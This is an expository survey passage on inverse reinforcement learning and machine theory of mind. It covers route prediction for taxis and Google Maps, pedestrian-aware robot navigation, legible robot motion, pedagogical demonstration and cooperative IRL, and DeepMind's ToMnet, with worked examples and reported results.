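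Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, reviewed seemingly conflicting results from infants of this age. Infants come to expect efficient, goal-directed reaching after practice with "sticky mittens", which let them pick up toys by touching them, but under some conditions they expect it without any practice. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, note that infants may benefit from the mittens by learning about cause and effect rather than by moving their arms, since they repeatedly see that touching a toy makes it move.

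## Taxi drivers and pedestrians: predicting routes from past journeys

An engineer who wants to predict where a taxi will turn can collect thousands of past journeys, whereas an infant who has seen six short scenes must rely mostly on assumptions about agents in general. IRL became a working tool for such predictions between 2004, when researchers used it to copy driving styles in a small simulator, and 2023, when researchers at Google applied it to the world's road network. Like the models in the maze studies, these systems infer what people want from how they move, and engineers judge them by whether they predict what people do next.

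### Matching an expert's averages

Driving involves many trade-offs, for example between keeping up speed and keeping a safe distance. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could both drive but couldn't write down a reward function for driving well. Their apprenticeship learning method gets one from a demonstration. It describes each state $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect is then

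$$w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The list $\mu(\pi)$ records how much of each feature the policy produces on average, such as time spent in each lane, with later moments discounted. If a learner's averages equal the expert's, the learner collects as much reward as the expert, whatever the weights $w$ are.

The algorithm starts with a random policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin, and computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage.

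Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The program imitated all five, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible, but its weights were sometimes strange. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The program copied this with weights of 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.51 for the right lane and −0.02 for driving off the road on the right. If these were the driver's desires, he would much rather leave the road than use the right lane. Nothing in the demonstration supports that, because he never left the middle lane.

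### The least committed explanation

Matching averages does not identify a single reward function or policy, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal and many policies produce the same averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to choose among them. A companion paper on the same data, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), illustrates the problem with a driver who covers 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drives in circles until reaching both totals.

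Suppose three routes take 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and drivers take 10.4 minutes on average. That average would fit 80% of drivers choosing the fastest route and 20% the slowest, or 60% choosing the fastest and 40% the middle one. But each of these splits assumes without evidence that nobody uses one of the routes. Ziebart and colleagues instead choose the split that fits the average and has the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In this example, 68% of drivers would take the fastest route, 24% the middle one and 8% the slowest.

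In general, let $P(\zeta)$ be the probability of route $\zeta$, $f_\zeta$ the route's features added up along its length, and $\tilde f$ the average features of the recorded journeys. The task is to maximise the entropy

$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) \log P(\zeta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$$

The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here $\theta$ for the features and $\alpha$ for the total. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each route's probability is zero:

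$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta - \alpha = 0$$

Solving for $P(\zeta)$ gives

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

The multipliers $\theta$ act as reward weights, so $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ is the route's total reward. $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Earlier models assumed that better choices are exponentially more likely, but here that rule follows from matching the averages and assuming nothing else. There is no separate $\beta$, because making the weights larger has the same effect as making the driver more reliable.

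With two routes, the weight is easy to find by hand. If the routes take 10 and 12 minutes and the average journey takes 10.4, then 80% of drivers must take the faster one. The odds are 4 to 1 for a difference of two minutes, so $e^{-2\theta} = 4$ and $\theta$ is about −0.69 per minute, which means each extra minute halves the odds of a driver taking that route. If roadworks then add a minute to the faster route, the model predicts that 67% of drivers will still take it, even though it was fitted without data on journeys during roadworks.

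A real road network has far too many routes for this. The program starts by guessing the weights and compares the features it predicts with the recorded ones. If the predicted routes use the interstate more than the recorded ones do, it lowers the reward for using the interstate and tries again. When each action always has the same result, as turning onto a road does, this search has a single best answer and can't get stuck at a worse one. To avoid listing every route, the program works back from the destination, adding up $e^{\text{reward}}$ one road segment at a time.

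Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method applies the softmax rule separately at every junction, so its predictions can differ from those of maximum entropy IRL. Suppose one road leads straight to the destination and another splits into two on the way, and all three routes are equally good. The two roads are equally good at the first junction, so the junction-by-junction rule gives the direct route 50% and the others 25% each, whereas maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third. The maze and food-truck models also apply the softmax rule one step at a time, so they would divide the probability the same way as Ramachandran and Amir's method.

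The 2008 method is only an approximation when actions have uncertain results. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey later extended the maximum entropy principle to agents who learn new information as they act.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 Yellow Cab drivers by GPS for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips, discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, too noisy or too circular, and used a fifth of the rest for training. Their MDP had more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves between them. Twenty-two features described the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the turns along a route. The researchers learned one set of weights for all the drivers, so the model did not capture differences in their preferences.

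The program then predicted the route of each remaining trip, given its start and destination. One competing method, maximum margin planning, looks for weights that make the recorded routes better than any alternative by a clear margin.

| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
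| Softmax at each junction (best version) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL was significantly better than every other method tested, but its lead over the junction-by-junction method was only one or two percentage points. Learning the drivers' preferences by either method mattered more than which of the two was used. Drivers often don't take the fastest route. In an earlier study cited in the paper, only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner.

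*Navigate Like a Cabbie* shows more clearly why a reward function is useful. Ziebart and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the trips and added features for the time of day, reported traffic and each road. When given the destination, the model predicted 93.2% of turns correctly. A simpler program, which counted what drivers had done before at each junction, was right at most 86.2% of the time.

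The counting program became less accurate when it used more detail about the destination. It was right 85.8% of the time when it ignored the destination, but 59.3% when it divided the map into four million squares and counted only trips that ended in the same square, because there were hardly any such trips. A reward function doesn't need separate examples for each destination. If drivers dislike sharp left turns, they presumably dislike them wherever they are going.

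### Working out where a driver is going

If the destination is unknown, the model can infer it with Bayes' rule. For a driver who has gone from $A$ to $B$,

$$P(\text{dest} \mid A \to B) \;\propto\; \frac{\sum_{B \to \text{dest}} e^{\text{reward}}}{\sum_{A \to \text{dest}} e^{\text{reward}}}\; P(\text{dest})$$

The top of the fraction adds up all the routes to a destination from where the driver is now, and the bottom adds up all the routes to it from where the journey began. The fraction is large if the driver has made good progress towards that destination. Suppose the station and the stadium are both 10 minutes away at the start, and after four minutes of driving the station is 6 minutes away and the stadium is 9. If each minute halves a route's probability, and we count only the fastest route to each place, the fraction is 16 for the station and 2 for the stadium. With equal priors, the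 probability that the driver is going to the station is 16/18, or 89%.

This is the same inference as in the fixed-goal maze model, M1, except that the costs are learned from recorded journeys. The learned costs added little accuracy when predicting destinations. After a tenth of the trip, the model's guess was on average 6.7 km from the true destination, compared with 7.7 km for Predestination, a system that assumes only that drivers take efficient routes. After 60% of the trip, Predestination was slightly closer (4.5 km against 4.7). Taxi drivers go to more places than most people do, so their destinations are harder to guess.

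### Robots that make way for people

A robot in a busy building needs to predict where people will walk so that it can keep out of their way. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009), the robot learns from earlier walks how strongly people avoid different features of their surroundings. It then predicts their routes with maximum entropy IRL and plans a path that balances reaching its own goal quickly against disturbing them. Because it learns about features rather than particular places, its predictions still work if someone moves the furniture or the robot goes to a different building. Ziebart and colleagues measured an improvement from planning this way.

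People also react to the robot, which makes their paths harder to predict. If the robot predicts where a man will step while he predicts what the robot will do, each prediction depends on the other. In 2016, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues avoided this loop in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by predicting everyone's paths together, including the robot's. Their model gives a probability to each combination of paths, treating the choice of passing on the left or the right separately from finer details such as speed and distance. The robot finds the most likely combination and follows its own path in it, recalculating five times a second.

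This assumes that everyone cooperates, which Kretzschmar and colleagues accept would be wrong for a crowd escaping from a building. It works well in an ordinary hallway. When two people walked side by side towards a robotic wheelchair and blocked its way, it predicted that they would make room and passed them without trouble. In another test, a man insisted on passing an obstacle on the side the wheelchair had chosen, so the wheelchair changed its plan and gave way.

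To measure the gain, the researchers recorded two people making way for a third in a hallway, then replaced the third person with a simulated robot. They compared their method with a planner that assumed people would keep the same speed and direction. When that planner had to stay at least 0.2 m from people, its closest approach averaged 0.16 m. When it had to stay at least 0.8 m away, it found no way through in 60% of the time steps and had to stop. The learned model never had to stop, and its closest approach averaged 0.34 m. However, the recorded people couldn't react to the robot and had been making way for a human, which probably favoured a robot that moved as a human would.

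The model also predicted people's paths more accurately than three other methods in recordings from a laboratory and a hotel entrance. But the researchers gave every method each person's final position in advance. They describe how a robot could infer a walker's destination with the formula used for taxis, but they didn't test this in the comparison, and the wheelchair was also given people's destinations.

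### The roads of the whole world

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used a road network with about 200 million states and trained on 110 million journeys people had made with the app's navigation on. The network is so large that even one adjustment of the weights can't be computed in the ordinary way, so they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward function for each. They also merged road segments where a driver has no choice of turn. This and another change to the network made training 2.7 times as fast.

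Their new algorithm plans carefully near the driver and roughly farther away. For the next $H$ steps, it weighs all routes, as maximum entropy IRL does. Beyond that, it assumes that the driver takes the single best route, which takes much less computation to find. Setting $H = 1$ gives Ramachandran and Amir's method, and an unlimited $H$ gives maximum entropy IRL. The best setting, $H = 10$, trained 70% faster than the original maximum entropy method and was slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also plan this way, considering many nearby routes and approximating the rest. The small gain in accuracy is weak evidence for this.

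The finished system exactly matched 49.6% of car journeys worldwide. Choosing the fastest route matched 38.9%, and adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns raised this to 42.8%. Barnes and colleagues report a relative gain over the hand-set version of 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for mopeds and scooters, which they tested only in selected cities.

The new algorithm contributed little of this accuracy. It gained 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers over the next-best IRL method, and the researchers counted differences as significant at p < 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05. A richer reward function made a bigger difference. When the reward was a weighted sum of features, the algorithm matched 45.5% of car journeys in the test cities. Also giving each road segment its own reward raised this to 49.3%, and adding a neural network raised it to 50.3%.

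Learning rewards also has a practical advantage over learning a policy. Google can calculate the reward of every road segment once, store it, and use an ordinary fast search to answer each request. With a policy, it would have to compute every turn again for each new destination.

### What forecasters use now

Researchers still use IRL to model how people choose routes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews work on route and activity choice that uses IRL and imitation learning. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) cites a 2023 model by Zhao and Liang that learns rewards which vary with context. It also describes a rival approach, RoutesFormer, which predicts routes more accurately by finding longer patterns in the recorded journeys. It criticises most such methods for not trying to estimate how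 undesirable each road seems to the driver.

Pedestrian forecasting has largely moved to neural networks that learn from recorded tracks how a path is likely to continue. Some of these networks still represent the walker's goal. *Goal Driven Long Term Trajectory Prediction* (2021) uses one part of a network to represent where a walker is heading and another to generate the path, instead of running a planner. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* lists newer forecasters based on transformers, diffusion models and large language models.

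According to the same paper, most new methods are scored by the distance between the predicted and actual positions, despite known problems with that measure. One alternative it recommends is the probability that the forecast gave to the path the person actually took, which Ziebart and colleagues were already reporting in 2008.

### Predicting people without modelling an observer

These systems show that people's journeys are efficient enough for a planner to predict many of them once we know what people try to avoid. This helps explain why expecting efficient behaviour would help an observer. It doesn't show that observers do expect it, and systems without a reward function or a planner can also predict where people will walk.

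A program that predicts people's behavior well can still be a bad model of how an observer would predict it. In the Block Words game, the model that best matched people's guesses also made their mistakes, which an engineer would want a program to avoid. The taxi and Google studies compared predictions only with what drivers did, not with what onlookers would have guessed.

Kretzschmar and colleagues asked ten people to watch animated paths and say whether each came from humans or a machine. The participants judged 79% of the real paths to be human, compared with 68% of the paths from Kretzschmar's model and 35% of those from a well-known model that treats walkers as if forces pushed and pulled them. The paths from Kretzschmar's model evidently looked natural, but the participants did not have to say what the walkers wanted.

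The systems also can't represent what a person believes. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the researchers took traffic features from an online service every 15 minutes, and the model treated drivers as if they had the same information. If a driver hadn't heard about an accident and drove into the queue, this could only count in the model as evidence that drivers don't much mind queues.

Barnes and colleagues give an example from Nottingham, where the map wrongly marked a road as private because there was a gate across it. The gate is never closed, and drivers went through. The system learned to predict this by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. That corrected the route but gave the wrong explanation of the drivers' behavior, because they had no special liking for that stretch and simply knew that the gate was open.

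## Robots that move so that people can read their goals

A wheelchair that predicts where pedestrians are going infers their goals from their movements, and the pedestrians have to infer the wheelchair's goal in the same way. A robot with a model of how people infer goals can choose movements that help them infer its own goal correctly. This is second-order inference, in which an agent chooses its actions based on what an observer will infer from them. It also offers a new test of the models in this field, because a model that describes observers correctly should help a robot show them its goal.

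Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two easily confused properties of motion in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Motion is predictable if it matches what you expect once you know the goal, and legible if it lets you guess the goal early and with confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) gave a longer account of this work in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, where they compared the two properties to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, which is predictable to anyone who knows them, but they write more carefully when someone else has to read a note.

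### A path that bends away

The robot's model of the observer is inverse planning, with almost the same formula that predicted taxi drivers' destinations. Let $C$ be the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low, and $V_G(Q)$ the lowest cost of getting from point $Q$ to goal $G$. After the robot's hand has moved from its start $S$ to $Q$,

$$P(G \mid S \to Q) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{-C(S \to Q)\, -\, V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\; P(G)$$

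The legibility of a whole path $\xi$ is the average probability of the true goal $G^*$ along the way, where $\xi_{0 \to t}$ is the path up to time $t$:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger for earlier moments, when the observer most needs the information.

Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart and a robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of the point midway between them. The robot will pick up the right-hand cup, and every 4 cm of movement carries a penalty of 1. If the hand goes straight to the cup, an observer with equal priors gives that cup a probability of 60% when the hand is 10 cm forward and 75% when it is 20 cm forward. If the hand instead swings out, to 10 cm right of its starting point when 10 cm forward and 15 cm right when 20 cm forward, the probabilities are 82% and 95%. Averaging the probabilities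 at the start and at 10, 20 and 30 cm forward, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, gives a score of 0.62 for the straight path and 0.73 for the curved one. The curved path is about 5 cm longer.

A robot can find such a path by starting with the most predictable one and gradually changing it to raise the score. Animators have long exaggerated movements to make them clear, and here the exaggeration followed from the formula without anyone programming it in.

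The formula also doesn't lower the score for a detour, however wild, because the cost of the path so far is the same for every goal and drops out of the comparison between them. With the cost that Dragan and Srinivasa used, which depends on squared speed, the program can keep gaining legibility by pushing the path outwards without limit. Real observers would start to wonder whether the robot was broken. The researchers therefore capped the cost of the path and called the range under the cap a trust region.

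### Do people guess sooner?

In an online study, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people videos of a hand reaching for one of two objects close together. The hand was either a person's or that of HERB, a two-armed robot, and a simpler version showed only a moving dot. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored 0, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable one (p = 0.019), while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Throughout the video, the estimated chance of a correct guess was higher for the legible path, though the advantage was smaller when the hand was human.

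Other participants knew the goal and rated how well the movement matched what they had imagined. They rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but this difference did not hold for HERB, and the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure. A robot has to know what observers expect before it can exploit those expectations, but when the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, they got five different answers. One thought that its hand was too big to pass the other object safely, and another expected it to push against that object for support.

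The trust region did better. In a second study, with 297 people and seven versions of the dot's path, moderate exaggeration clearly raised scores, and the path explained about 20% of the variation in them. Scores stopped rising at a cap of 40 and had not fallen significantly even at 320. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were less confident at 320 than at 40, and more inclined to think that the dot was going to neither goal. The model could not produce that inference, because its list of possible goals contained only the two.

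These results show that the model of the observer is good enough to be useful. They are weaker evidence that people infer goals by running a planner backwards, because someone who only noticed which way the hand was heading would also guess the goal sooner from the curved path.

Guessing a robot's goal sooner is more useful when people can act on the guess. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person fetched the ingredients for that colour. Teamwork was most fluent with legible motion, less fluent with predictable motion, and least fluent with paths planned only to avoid collisions, although the researchers had chosen particularly unclear examples of those paths. To the researchers' surprise, participants also said the motion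 that was easiest to work with best matched their expectations. A follow-up suggested that this happens only when people have to work out the robot's goal.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes how researchers have since moved from hand-written cost functions towards systems that learn to produce legible motion. Others have changed what the motion conveys. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot arm helps a user steer it and has no goal of its own, so its movement shows its estimate of what the user wants. The amount of control it takes over shows how certain that estimate is.

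### Showing and doing

People also adapt their actions for an audience. Someone cooking chicken for dinner washes their hands and carries on, but someone teaching a beginner might make a point of the washing, so that the beginner learns to keep raw meat away from other food. In 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled this by putting an IRL observer inside the demonstrator. The observer sees a trajectory $j$, assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task, and computes a posterior for each reward function $R$. The demonstrator then favours trajectories that give the true reward function a high posterior:

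$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the demonstrator picks a trajectory at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the probability of picking the most informative one approaches 1. Informative choices also matter when teaching with examples. The set {2, 18, 202} teaches the idea of even numbers better than {2, 2, 2}, because a learner who saw only the second set might think the lesson was about the number 2.

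Two experiments each had 60 participants, recruited online. One group did a task and the other showed it to a partner. In the first experiment, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. One goal had two equally short routes, but one of these began by heading towards a different goal. In the second, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose participants 2 points, and participants knew which colours were safe. The showing group expected a learner to see their route and then cross a different grid, and the learner's points would add to their own bonus.

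| Behaviour | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1: routes that set the goal apart from the others (out of 3) | 1.05 | 1.82 |
| Exp. 1: swerving routes to the lower-right goal (out of 3) | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Exp. 2: variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Exp. 2: share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Exp. 2: returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

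All these differences were statistically significant, and the model had predicted every one except the swerving. People may have swerved to stress that they were now heading straight for the goal. The returns are the most revealing difference, because looping back and forth over safe tiles doesn't help anyone who only wants to reach the goal. An ordinary planner fitted the doing group better and the teaching model fitted the showing group better, even when the planner was allowed any amount of noise, so carelessness alone does not explain the extra steps.

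Ho and colleagues also gave the routes from the second experiment to a standard IRL program, which models the person as just doing a task. The program recovered the true rewards more accurately from the showing group's routes. The researchers did not test whether human learners benefited too.

### A reward that only one of them knows

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled teaching as a two-player game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state and on both their actions. Only the person knows $\theta$, the numbers that specify the reward. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ and learns from what the person does. It tries to satisfy the person's desires, whereas a naive use of IRL might have it adopt them as its own. For example, a robot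 that sees someone making coffee should help that person get coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

This resembles the model of helping, in which one agent's reward depended on another's, except that here the person has a reason to make their desires clear. In the paper's main example, the person and then the robot make paperclips and staples. The person can make two of one kind or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If together they produce $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples, the reward is $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$.

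Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person likes staples slightly better. Acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will infer that the person likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 at the start but gains them 4.1 later.

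Over both turns, a mixed demonstration gives a reward of $1 + 50 = 51$, and two staples give $92(1-\theta)$. The mixed demonstration is therefore better than two staples when $\theta$ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, better than two paperclips when $\theta$ is below 51/92 (about 0.55). A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ was exactly 0.5. The best demonstration therefore differs from the best performance, which contradicts the usual assumption in IRL that a demonstrator is just doing the task well.

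Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed the advantage of instructive demonstrations in a simulated grid with 500 random reward functions and no human participants. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator visited other good spots too, and the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and planned better. The optimal solution also requires the two players to agree on their policies beforehand, which the researchers say is clearly infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later introduced a much faster way to solve such games without assuming that the person is rational. In the larger games this made solvable, the person still taught, and the robot interpreted the person's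 actions as teaching.

### Mistaking a doer for a teacher

Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in a later paper that a demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is teaching. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. People who are just going somewhere take the grass half the time if it is allowed and never if it is forbidden. People who are teaching always take it if it is allowed, to show that it is.

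The robot starts with equal priors and sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just walking, it assigns a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 33%, to the grass being allowed. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. But when the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking still uses the pavement half the time, and each time a robot that assumes teaching will be wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden. The opposite mistake does less harm, because a robot that takes a teacher for an ordinary walker still favours the right conclusion, though too weakly.

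Milli and Dragan proved that this holds for every game in which both players receive the same reward. Let $U(H,R)$ be that reward for a person $H$ and a robot $R$, where $D$ stands for doing, or for assuming that the person is doing, and $T$ for teaching, or for assuming it. Then

$$U(H_T,R_T) \ge U(H_T,R_D) \ge U(H_D,R_D) \ge U(H_D,R_T)$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because, when the robot assumes a doer, a teacher does at least as well with it as a doer does.

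They then ran both kinds of robot on the coloured-tile routes from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. As the proof predicts, wrongly assuming that people were teaching was worse than wrongly assuming that they were just doing the task. But even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the other. One reason is that only 70% of people in the showing group fitted the teaching model better than the doing model. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so people must also depart from the teaching model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

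The teaching model predicted the showing group's actions better than the doing model did, but it was no better for inferring rewards. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen. If only one reward function could lead to an action, the action identifies that function even if the model is wrong about how often people take the action. Errors about ambiguous actions matter much more, and a model that predicts behaviour well overall can still make them. Studies that judge a model of theory of mind by how well it predicts what people do can therefore overestimate how well it infers their rewards.

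### When the observer has a different map

Persiani and Hellström dropped the earlier assumption that the observer and the robot know the same things about the world in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. They describe a robot searching a building for people while a commander outside follows it on a map that doesn't show the obstacles. To make its destination clear, the robot has to work out how its route looks on the commander's map, where a detour round rubble might look like a trip to another room.

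One method uses existing planning software to generate up to 200 different plans for the robot's goal, then translates each into what the observer would see. For every candidate goal, it divides the length of the shortest plan by the length of the shortest plan that includes the actions seen so far. If the shortest way to a room takes 10 steps and the shortest way consistent with the robot's movements takes 12, the ratio is 0.83. A softmax rule turns these ratios into probabilities. The program then scores each plan by how well it reveals the true goal, subtracts a penalty for length, and picks the plan with the highest score.

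Persiani and Hellström tried this on nine standard planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering goods. When the simulated observer saw every action and there was no penalty for longer plans, plans in a campus problem scored 32% higher on legibility and were 10% longer. In the blocks problem the score more than doubled, but the plans were over six times as long because the program had found loops of actions that kept signalling the goal. A moderate penalty cut the gain in the blocks problem to 24%, with plans still two and a half times as long, and a strong penalty removed the gain.

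The observers in these tests were programs that inferred goals with the same formula the planner used to choose plans, so the results can't show whether people would find the plans clearer. Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work.

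## ToMnet: a neural network that learns to predict agents from examples

In each inverse-planning model so far, a researcher wrote the planner and chose its assumptions, such as that agents dislike walking, that walls block their view and that agents choose actions by the softmax rule. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind left out the planner and trained a neural network, ToMnet, on recordings of many simulated agents to learn how such agents behave.

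### Three networks in one

In each round of training, ToMnet predicts what one agent will do. It receives recordings of that agent in a few earlier mazes and of the agent's moves so far in the current maze, but no description of the agent's goals.

The first part, the character net, turns each earlier recording $\tau_j$ into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The second part, the mental state net, summarises the current episode up to the previous step:

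$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f_\theta(\tau_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g_\phi(\tau_{0:t-1},\, e_{\text{char}})$$

The character summary can hold what stays the same about an agent, such as its favourite object. The mental summary can hold what changes, such as what the agent has seen in this maze. The third part, the prediction net, combines both summaries with the current state $x_t$ and gives a probability $\hat\pi$ for each possible next action. It also predicts which objects the agent will pick up and which squares it will visit. The penalty for a bad prediction of the next action $a_t$ is

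$$L = -\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$$

The penalty is 1.61 if the network gave the agent's actual move a probability of 20%, and 0.22 if it gave it 80%. Training adjusts all three parts together to reduce the penalties.

The network doesn't need a planner because its weights are the same for every agent. If most agents take short routes, the network predicts best with weights that favor short routes. Information specific to one agent has to come through the two summaries. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the character summary to a posterior.

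They checked this comparison with agents simple enough for an exact answer. Each agent had fixed probabilities for five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) and ignored its surroundings. A number $\alpha$ described the population it came from. When $\alpha$ is small, each agent nearly always repeats one action, and when it is large, agents mix their actions. An ideal observer who has seen $N$ actions, $n_a$ of them action $a$, should predict

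$$P(a \text{ next}) = \frac{\alpha + n_a}{5\alpha + N}$$

After seeing an agent go left once, this observer expects it to go left again with 96% probability if $\alpha = 0.01$, but only 25% if $\alpha = 3$. ToMnet's predictions closely followed the formula after training on 1,000 agents from a population, although it never received the formula or $\alpha$.

A learned prior can also produce wrong predictions about agents from a different population. An ideal observer calibrated to the first population would put a 96% chance on an agent from the second repeating its action, but the agent would do so only about a quarter of the time. ToMnet likewise predicted agents from its training population better than agents from other populations. When the researchers trained it on both populations, it learned a prior that covered both kinds of agent.

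### Predicting agents that want something

The next agents pursued goals in mazes of 11 by 11 squares. Each strongly preferred one of four objects, received a penalty of 0.01 per step and planned perfectly. Given one complete journey by a new agent, ToMnet could predict the agent's next move, its chosen object and its likely route in a new maze. Another version received only one move from each of up to ten earlier mazes, and its predictions improved with more moves. With no moves, it still predicted that agents would leave corners and would take an object if it was the only one they could reach.

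The researchers then gave a fifth of the agents a penalty of 0.5 per step, so these agents usually went to the nearest object. If an agent had gone out of its way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take the nearest one again. This resembles the infants' inference from effort to desire, though the network never has to output a reward or a penalty. When the researchers restricted the character summary to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object ended up close together, but someone still has to work out what the clusters mean.

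Some later agents were neural networks, trained by trial and error to reach a star and then a favourite object. One kind was blind, one could see nearby squares but had no memory, and one had both sight and memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others. The table gives ToMnet's average penalties on the new agents, with lower numbers being better.

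| Parts of ToMnet in use | Next action | Objects picked up | Squares visited later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A penalty of 1.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 33% for the action the agent took, and a penalty of 0.73 corresponds to 48%. When the researchers gave the full network another agent's character summary, the penalty rose to 1.69, which is worse than guessing among the five actions at random (1.61). The network's predictions therefore depend heavily on having the right agent's summary.

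ToMnet also revealed two groups of agents that the researchers had not known about. When they limited how much information the character summary could carry, the agents without memory split into those that followed walls clockwise and those that followed them anticlockwise. A model with a hand-written planner could have found these groups only if someone had thought of wall-following beforehand.

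### A Sally–Anne test in a maze

To test for false beliefs, the researchers used agents with memory that could see only two squares in each direction. ToMnet's input showed the whole maze. When an agent stepped on the star, the four objects had a 10% chance of instantly changing places. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 such agents and tested it on 40 others, with four earlier episodes from each.

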